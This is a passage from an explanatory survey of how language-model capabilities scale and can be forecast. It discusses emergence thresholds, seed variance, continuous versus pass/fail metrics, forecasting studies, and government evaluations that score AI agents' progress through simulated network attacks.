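Suppose L∞ is 1.8 and α is 0.3 (invented values). A loss threshold of 2.25 then corresponds to a model of about 14 × N₀ parameters, and a threshold of 2.15 to about 33 × N₀. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 more than doubles the model size needed to reach it.

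The curves have a corner at the threshold, not a vertical jump. In the researchers' formula, performance above guessing is zero when the loss is higher than η and increases as the loss falls below it. If the increase starts from zero, only the rate of improvement changes suddenly. A forecaster with results only from the flat stretch would still miss the coming rise, though one with several results from beyond the corner might be able to extrapolate it. It's also impossible to tell from the graphs whether the corner is real or just a smooth curve that bends quickly.

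The evidence for the threshold is limited. Only the three long runs show the rise, because the 28 shorter ones stayed close to guessing on all four datasets. The researchers applied the continuous metrics only to MMLU and C-Eval. On GSM8K a model writes out its reasoning and gets credit for a correct final answer, so the p^L model could still explain the late rise there. The researchers also couldn't confirm the threshold on other developers' models. The open Pythia family has public snapshots from partway through training, but its largest model doesn't beat guessing on MMLU or GSM8K. Meta's LLaMA family has no such public snapshots.

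### Training runs that fall into two clusters

All these studies train one or very few models at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in random seed. (Rosie Zhao, the first author, did not write the monograph discussed earlier.) The team found that at many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the task and one that couldn't, with few in between.

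The main task was addition. The researchers trained transformers on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, to see whether they had learned a method that works beyond the training lengths. They gave the models hints about digit positions and let them write the answer backwards, which makes the task easier. They varied the number of layers and the layer width separately, and trained 200 models at each size. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250 models per size.

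The smallest addition models all failed at 40 digits. Once a model had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier tokens), some runs succeeded while others of the same size failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which this split abruptly appeared as the minimum capacity for learning the task. The share of successful runs then grew with size and exceeded half only in models larger than this minimum.

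Exact match could have produced these clusters, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by their loss on the worst token of each answer:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i}\,\text{loss}(x_i)$$

Here X is the set of test sums and x_i is token i of the correct answer x. The score uses the maximum because averaging can hide a rare mistake. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 4, the average is only 0.11. The maximum is demanding, but it has no cutoff, so a small change in the losses can change the error only slightly. The addition models still fell into two clusters under this score. For counting, the failing cluster was more spread out.

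#### How a gradual change in the odds becomes a jump

If each training run either succeeds or fails, a developer who trains one model per size can see a jump even when the chance of success rises steadily. For example, if failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success rises by 20 points with each size, the score can still go from 5% to 90% between one size and the next.

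| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% and 90% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points at every step, but no single model scores close to 50%, so a curve drawn through one run per size has to jump somewhere. In this example, the curve has a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and a 41% chance of showing a larger model doing worse than a smaller one somewhere in the series. The size at which the jump appears depends on luck, although the odds of a high score rise gradually with size.

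The measured addition results resemble this example. The most common accuracy among runs jumped at a particular model size, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually. The exception was the step from two to three layers, where success first became possible.

On the counting task, when the researchers kept the number of layers fixed and widened the models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, and the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. An apparent loss of ability at a larger size can therefore also come from a lower chance that a run succeeds.

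#### The test on MMLU

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The main text describes 80 randomised versions for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some experiments on the larger model.

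When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most versions of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the versions split into two clusters, one still near zero and one at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around or above chance. The larger model had no cluster near zero at 10%.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the MMLU answers. To check whether the clusters were due to chance, they used Hartigan's dip test to assess whether the values could plausibly come from a distribution with one peak. The test takes the curve showing the share of runs at or below each loss value and finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve is closest. The "dip" is the largest gap between the two curves. If the runs form two well-separated groups, the measured curve has a flat stretch between them. No single-peaked distribution can match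 that shape, so the dip is large.

For the smaller model trained on the 10% mixture, the test gave p < 0.001, meaning that samples of that size from a single-peaked distribution would very rarely produce such a large dip. By contrast, the loss on the training text had one smooth peak across 80 seeds. A continuous score can also make runs look more divided than accuracy does. In some conditions, the loss on MMLU showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, for example among models that all scored near zero.

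This is the strongest evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes, because it comes from many runs and a formal test. But it shows less about what the models know. A score near 0% is far below guessing, so the model isn't producing valid answers. The split is mostly between models that have learned to answer with one of the letters and models that haven't. Zhao and colleagues make this point too, and they attribute the jumps on MMLU in general to learning this format.

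If they are right, the threshold at a loss of 2.2 might also mark the point where models learn the multiple-choice format. But the researchers who identified the threshold found that scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam with a similar format, improved from the start, which is evidence against this. They think MMLU scores start improving later because its questions are harder.

#### A grammatical rule and the limits of the evidence

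Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in a task unrelated to answer formats, in which they trained small models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules gave different results on the test sentences. Models with three layers scored around 70% and formed one cluster. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The split was again significant under a continuous loss.

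None of these experiments shows that a leading commercial model would turn out differently with another seed. The models trained from scratch are tiny. The Qwen experiments randomise only the last layers of a trained model, then train it on a narrow data mixture that doesn't fully restore its original MMLU score. Van der Wal and colleagues found that internal representations, and the times at which they form, are largely consistent across seeds, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. That finding is compatible with the experiments above if seeds matter mainly near the model size at which a task first becomes learnable, but nobody has trained enough large models to check.

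### Hard and easy questions that move in opposite directions

A surviving jump can also come from averaging over questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks. They used a variant of the Brier score that considers only the correct option:

$$\text{score}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(1-p_t)^2$$

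Here K is the number of questions and p_t is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the available options. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

On questions in Persian, accuracy jumped but the continuous score rose smoothly. On MMLU and arithmetic, the continuous score still rose sharply.

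To find out why, Wu and Lo sorted each task's questions by difficulty, using the scores of models below the jump. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and later recovered, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to climb at about the model size where scores on the easiest questions started their second rise. These results are a measured example of what Zhao's monograph, discussed in the previous section, described in principle: opposing trends can produce a jump.

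One proposed explanation for the early decline on hard questions is that as models grow, they first learn a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. One MMLU question is which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave it an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question didn't include "doesn't". However, they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the "doesn't" wouldn't explain that.

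For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to "double descent", a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. They don't test this explanation.

Sorting the questions by how smaller models scored on them may produce part of the pattern. Suppose the smaller models can only guess on a subject but share a bias toward certain answers. Questions on which this bias gives the wrong answer would count as hard, and those on which it happens to give the right answer would count as easy. Larger models without the bias would then do better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, even if they could only guess too. This effect can't explain why scores on both groups rise after the jump, but it could exaggerate the contrast between the groups before the jump. Sorting the questions with a separate set of small models would help to measure the effect.

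#### Forecasting the rise

Wu and Lo use the two trends in a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It takes only the models below the jump and divides the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. It fits one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, extends both to larger models, and takes their average. A straight line fitted to the same small models then converts the predicted continuous score into accuracy:

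$$\text{accuracy}(x)=G\left(\frac{F_{\text{easy}}(x)+F_{\text{hard}}(x)}{2}\right)+C$$

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, the F terms are the two fitted curves, and G is the conversion to accuracy. The constant C makes the average prediction match the average accuracy of the small models. The fit omits the medium group because its scores are assumed to lie between those of the other two groups.

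Wu and Lo compared this with the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve directly to accuracy. On MMLU, their method predicted the coming rise but the S-shaped curve didn't. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but didn't capture how the improvement accelerated.

This is better evidence of predictability than a smooth curve drawn afterwards, because the method never fits the larger models' scores. But it still uses hindsight. Wu and Lo located the jump from the full accuracy curve, including the models they were trying to predict, and used its location to decide which models counted as small. They also chose the types of curve after seeing the trends. For the hard group they used a parabola, which keeps rising once it has turned upwards, so the choice builds in an eventual improvement. A real forecaster would have to choose the curve before knowing whether scores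 would turn. Wu and Lo add that some tasks with an apparent jump may not show the two opposing trends.

On MMLU, the sharp rise remains under a continuous score, but at least part of it could come from combining groups of questions whose scores each change more gradually. If so, ruling out the pass/fail metric as the cause wouldn't establish that any single ability appeared suddenly.

### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

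Averaging can also hide sudden changes. The pre-training loss is an average over all the tokens in a huge body of text, and any one skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it suddenly cuts the loss on those tokens from 6 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0005. If a model learned 1,000 such skills at different times, the average would fall by 0.5 in total, and the curve would look smooth even though the model learned each skill suddenly.

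Wu and Lo mention one theory of this kind, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which aims to explain sudden drops in cross-entropy in predicting single tokens. There is also direct evidence of such drops. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues followed the loss on one million individual tokens through five training runs in 2024. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs. Someone who has watched one run can therefore predict these changes in the next, whereas the success of the addition models depended on the seed.

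Because these measurements use the loss itself, the sudden changes can't come from a pass/fail metric. But a sudden change on one token isn't necessarily a new capability, since the model might have learned a common phrase. To establish a new capability, researchers would have to find groups of tokens that depend on the same skill and show that the losses on those tokens change together.

Measures of a model's output are harder to draw conclusions from. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write text like Shakespeare's one character at a time. They report a sudden shift from fragments to coherent words that doesn't show in the loss curve. One of their measures counts correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if all its letters fit together, so the count, like exact match, could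 jump while the prediction of single letters improves steadily.

An abrupt change in performance can also follow a gradual change inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe this in "grokking", where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. The parts of the network that carry out a general method for solving the task develop gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. Performance on new examples jumps once the general method dominates and the memorised answers have faded. Someone who could measure those parts directly might be able to predict the jump before it was detectable in the scores on new examples.

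## What continuous scores predict about pass/fail results, and where they fail

A continuous score can predict a larger model's pass/fail score only if the continuous score is predictable for that model and determines how often the model passes.

### Forecasting in two steps

The usual method handles these requirements one at a time. A developer trains several small models and fits a curve that predicts their loss on the correct answers from their size, data or compute. The developer then fits a second curve to the same models, which predicts accuracy from that loss. To forecast a large model's accuracy, the developer extends the first curve to that model and uses the predicted loss as the input to the second.

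Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. That forecast covered only one benchmark, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, according to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Ai2, tried the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the results of two target models from Ai2's OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets, and the larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

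In these tests the model sees the question without the options. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer's text, divided by its length in bytes. The option with the lowest loss by the same measure counts as the model's choice. Bhagia and colleagues avoided the format in which a model picks a letter from A to D, because models don't learn to do that until they have several billion parameters. Avoiding it removes one source of apparent jumps from the results they forecast.

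The loss curve depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The accuracy curve is S-shaped:

$$\text{accuracy}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

The researchers fit the constants a, b and k for each benchmark. When a is positive and k is negative, accuracy is near b at high loss and approaches a + b as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b.

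The forecasts missed by 3.8 percentage points on average for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, they were within 2 points for both models. On ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, the loss curve overestimated the loss, so the forecasts underestimated accuracy.

The final forecast can be accurate even if both curves are wrong. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that Bhagia and colleagues left out of their eight main tasks because it was too noisy, the forecast loss for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.4%. The accuracy curve was off by 4.3% even with the true loss as input. The combined forecast was off by only 1.8%, presumably because the errors partly cancelled.

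The method works worst when every small model still scores near chance. Suppose a four-option benchmark follows the accuracy curve with a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8, and the small models all have losses of 1.4 or more. Their accuracy is then at most 25.2%. If L₀ were 0.6, it would be at most 25.0%, and 14,000 questions would be too few to distinguish the two curves reliably. Even with a perfect forecast that a large model's loss will be 0.7, we wouldn't know whether to expect 80% accuracy, as the first curve predicts, or 45%, as the second does.

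Several research groups, including the one that reported the loss threshold of 2.2, have concluded that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task until some models already beat chance on it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) summarises their claims. If these groups are right, two-step forecasting works best after a jump has begun, when a developer has less need of a warning.

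### Measuring rare successes

On tasks where a model writes its own answer, a forecaster can extrapolate from smaller models' rare successes instead of from their loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, using programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the forecast used a power law fitted to smaller training runs and extended it across a thousandfold gap in compute.

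OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is much more sensitive to hard problems than the average pass rate is. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 0.1%, for an average pass rate of about 45%. If a larger model raises only the second rate, to 1%, the average pass rate barely changes, but the average logarithm rises as much as if both rates had roughly tripled. This makes early progress visible, but it also means that a correct forecast of the average logarithm doesn't determine the average pass rate. OpenAI noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale even when the aggregate trend was smooth.

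A model may fail every attempt in an ordinary test, and the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. PassUntil, a method by Hu and colleagues, deals with this by sampling answers until one passes. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000 attempts on average for its first pass. One pass gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but continuing to ten passes, which takes about 100,000 attempts, narrows the standard error to about a third of the rate.

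In principle, repeated sampling can measure any pass rate above zero, which removes the problem of limited resolution described earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it takes a lot of compute and needs a way to check each answer. Unit tests can check a program quickly, but 100,000 attempts at a task that takes an hour, or that needs a human judge, are impractical for most evaluators. Even with a measured rate of 1 in 10,000, a forecaster still has to assume some curve along which it will rise.

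A related approach gives each model k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average will solve the problem in 63% of such trials if k is 100. Krajewski and colleagues found that, for a fixed training budget, the negative logarithm of this pass rate Q falls roughly as a power of k. They combined k with training compute C in one formula:

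$$\log(-\log Q)=\log A+\alpha\log C+\beta\log k+\delta\,\log C\,\log k$$

They fitted it to HumanEval results from training runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with at most 32 attempts. Its average relative error was 7.9% on the held-out results, which came from larger runs or more attempts.

In a 2024 paper on predicting emergent capabilities, Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as another way to get information from models that still fail a task. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of the task itself, and it can lift a small model's score above chance. Researchers can then use the sizes at which fine-tuned models start to succeed to estimate the size at which models without that training will. This requires an assumption about how fine-tuning shifts that size, which researchers can check only on tasks where larger models already succeed without fine-tuning.

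### What tests in 2025 found

Three papers from 2025 reach different conclusions about such forecasts, partly because they test different things. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the most pessimistic. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether task performance followed a simple curve when plotted against loss on general text. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) did. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or jumped only at larger scales.

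The trend also depended on choices that might seem harmless, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, models trained on two collections of text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better. On another benchmark, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

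The 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie and colleagues counted an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method assumes that shape. They also plotted results against loss on general text, not loss on the task's correct answers. Some of the irregularity came from the range of models used. BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models with similar losses, but a trend was easier to see in a set with a wider range of losses. Even so, the result is a good reason not to trust a forecasting formula on a new task just because it worked on MMLU.

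In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues looked for features of a benchmark that make small models informative about large ones. Their "signal" is the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of comparable models, divided by the average score. Their "noise" is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, again divided by the average. If models score between 30% and 40% and a single model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.

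This kind of noise can look like progress. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, so a rise of that size between neighbouring models might not have appeared if the developer had stopped training slightly earlier.

The researchers then compared each benchmark's usual pass/fail score with bits-per-byte, a loss on the correct answer like the one in the ladder study. For each score, they measured how well small models' results predicted the result of a 13-billion-parameter model. They also compared pairs from 25 collections of training text, measuring how often the collection that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. They call this share "decision accuracy", and random guessing would get 50%.

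| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, pass/fail | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Forecast error, pass/fail | Forecast error, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, pass/fail | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% | 68.3% | 95.3% |
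| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Jeopardy (quiz) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Bits-per-byte helped most in mathematics and programming, where small models solve too few problems for a pass/fail score to separate them. It improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced forecast error on 73%. But the forecast error was much larger on SQuAD and Jeopardy.

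Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy by ranking the small and large models on the same score, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits-per-byte in small models predicts how larger models rank on bits-per-byte. It doesn't show that bits-per-byte predicts passing. To find out which training text will produce the model that solves the most problems, a developer would have to rank the small models by bits-per-byte and the large ones by problems solved. The forecast errors don't show that bits-per-byte predicts passing either. They are also relative errors, so a score that changes little with scale can have a small error under almost any forecast.

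The paper by Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, questions whether the loss is needed at all. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Solving for Q gives the same form as the exact-match formula in the 2023 mirage paper, with compute in place of parameters. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, a score of 20% rises to 45%, then 67%, then 82%.

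They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The formula's average relative error was 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the forecast loss, which the conversion to accuracy magnifies. Elsewhere in the paper, the same formula has an average error of 4.7% over twelve benchmarks, so its advantage may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

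Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they tried to predict accuracy in one step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about 200 times beyond their largest small run, to models trained on far more text per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues, for their main test, kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed and extrapolated over a much shorter range. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their forecast starts once a model has visibly begun to succeed. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a compute threshold that varies by task.

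By the end of 2025, developers could often forecast a model's score on a familiar benchmark to within a few points, if the training method stayed the same and the small models already did better than guessing. Tests of these forecasts used models that had not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants, which Krajewski and colleagues warn can change benchmark accuracy. The forecasts are much less useful for an ability that no existing model shows.

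### From the right answer's probability to a pass or a fail

In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues traced where the connection between scores and scale weakens in multiple-choice tests. Using five families of public models and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. They repeated this at each stage of turning log-likelihood into accuracy.

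On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. But when the correct answer's probability was then divided by the total probability of all the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.

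The drop comes from the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.010 and the wrong one 0.005, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.030. The right answer has become twice as likely, but its share of the listed options has fallen from 67% to 40%, so the larger model fails a question that the small one passed. A forecast based only on the right answer's probability would have been that the larger model would do better.

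Even the exact probability of the right answer may not determine the result. In Schaeffer and colleagues' example, a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. The outcome depends on how it divides the other 0.6:

| Probabilities (right option first) | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.48 | Pass |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.92 | 0.62 | Fail |

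The Brier score distinguishes the two cases because it uses all four probabilities, but that also makes it as hard to predict from the right answer's probability alone. In the two-option example, it worsens from 0.22 to 0.72 while the right answer's probability doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues found that moving from the normalised probability to the Brier score barely changed the correlations and recovered none of the correlation lost through normalisation. This qualifies the 2023 result for LaMDA, because a Brier score can make a past jump look smooth without making the next model's result any easier to forecast.

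Switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further, though some of that drop is built into the measure. If the smallest of eight models ordered by compute fails a question and the other seven pass, the rank correlation between passing and compute is only 0.58, even though the pattern isn't erratic, because seven models share the same score. This effect can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the scores are still continuous at that stage.

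These correlations describe single questions, whereas developers usually forecast a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't average out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the result on one question and make no difference on the next. However, when Bhagia and colleagues put the true loss of their large models into the accuracy curve, the average relative error was less than 4%. Average loss can apparently predict average accuracy well for models with the same architecture and training text, even if results on single questions are erratic. The relationship may not hold for models trained differently.

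*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, described earlier, gives another reason to expect problems when predicting pass/fail results from continuous scores. The models came from Meta's OPT family and had 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On the tasks with late jumps, the gap between right and wrong options started to widen only in the two largest models, with 30 and 175 billion parameters, once their perplexity on general text fell below 8.

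A forecaster therefore has to predict the difference between two falling losses, which is harder than predicting either loss. Suppose a model's true loss is 2.0 on the right answer and 2.1 on the best wrong one. An error of 3% would be reasonable for a loss forecast, but if the forecast is 3% too high for the right answer and 3% too low for the wrong one, the predicted losses are 2.06 and 2.04, and the wrong answer ranks first.

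One possible remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, which suggests that such forecasts might be possible. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers didn't test any forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, but it made forecasts worse on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They used an average over the benchmark, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues think that predicting accuracy requires a separate forecast for every wrong option of every question.

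### When the model writes its own answer

A multiple-choice test at least lists all the answers that count. If a model writes freely, many different texts may pass, and its pass rate is the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{correct outputs}}p(y)$$

A model's pass rate is the total probability it gives to all correct answers, but log-likelihood on a reference answer reflects the probability of only one of them. Suppose one model writes a working program 80% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 equally good versions, so it gives the reference version a probability of 0.08%. Another model has memorised the reference and writes it 30% of the time but otherwise fails. The second model has a much higher log-likelihood on the reference even though its pass rate is much lower.

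Scoring a reference answer also involves giving the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. For example, a solution might multiply 12 by 4 and then add 5. A model might give 48 a probability of 0.3 and 46 a higher one. Once it has the 48 from the reference, it may give the final 53 a probability of 0.99. If the model generated the most likely text itself, it would write 46 and continue to a wrong answer. The 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would finish its own solution.

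A continuous score can also understate how often a model succeeds. If the reference answer is just "53", its likelihood measures whether the model can give the answer immediately, but the same model might reach 53 reliably after writing out several lines of working. The probability of the bare answer can therefore be a poor guide to how often systems succeed when they write long chains of reasoning before answering.

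Long reference answers are also a problem because most of their tokens may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens and only 10 of them decide the result. If a larger model cuts the loss on the other 190 from 0.5 to 0.3 by imitating the style better, the average loss falls by 0.19 even if the model is no closer to solving the problem. A lower loss can therefore be weak evidence of ability. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* reports that larger OPT models had lower perplexity even on texts in which every token had been replaced with a random one.

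There is less evidence on how much these effects matter in practice than there is for multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Lyu and colleagues showing that scores based on the probabilities of listed answers often differ from scores on freely written ones, but their own experiments cover only multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which continuous proxy the two-step method should use for programming or exact-match tasks. Their direct formula doesn't need a proxy because it predicts the pass rate from compute. Choosing a proxy is even harder for an agent that takes hundreds of actions on a computer, because it can reach the same goal in many ways and there may be no reference answer.

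## Task completion, partial credit and fitted ability scales in tests of AI agents

Developers of leading AI models rarely release their models' output probabilities, so outside evaluators usually can't compute log-likelihoods or Brier scores. Many recent claims of sudden progress concern agents, models that carry out a task by taking many actions on a computer. Evaluators can give an agent a graded score by counting the steps or checkpoints it completes, or by fitting a continuous ability scale to results from many tasks.

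### Steps and completions in a simulated network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

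From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the completion rate rose from 0% to 30%, while the share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%. Ten attempts per model are too few to estimate the completion rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and 0% to 31% for Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to finish and three of the twenty runs succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview runs about 11% of the time.

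The arithmetic of exact match on long answers applies here too. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a run ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then p³², and the average number of steps completed is

$$\text{average steps}=\frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
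| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

Under this formula, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to p = 0.953, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to p = 0.976. Halving the failure rate per step would be enough to explain the difference in average steps. These values of p imply completion rates of 22% and 46%. Both models finished less often than that, but with ten runs each, the shortfall could be chance.

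The averages also hint that some steps are much harder than others. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. The formula predicts only 13 or 14 for unfinished runs at p = 0.976. Stalling past the halfway point suggests an obstacle in the later part of the attack. The unfinished runs averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's overall average, so most of the gain in average steps came from the finished runs. Average steps and completions are therefore not independent evidence.

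Both scores also depend on the token budget. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress near that limit. A run that ended at step 18 might have got further with more tokens, but the formula counts it as a failure at step 19.

Counting steps is most useful for models that never finish the task. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. Opus 4.5 had no completions in the April results, so completion rates would have been little help in measuring the gap.

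By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But AISI points out that its estimates of leading systems' abilities can change when it tests a later version of the same model. A chart with one point per model name would miss such a change or attribute it to the next release.

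#### A harder simulation in December 2026

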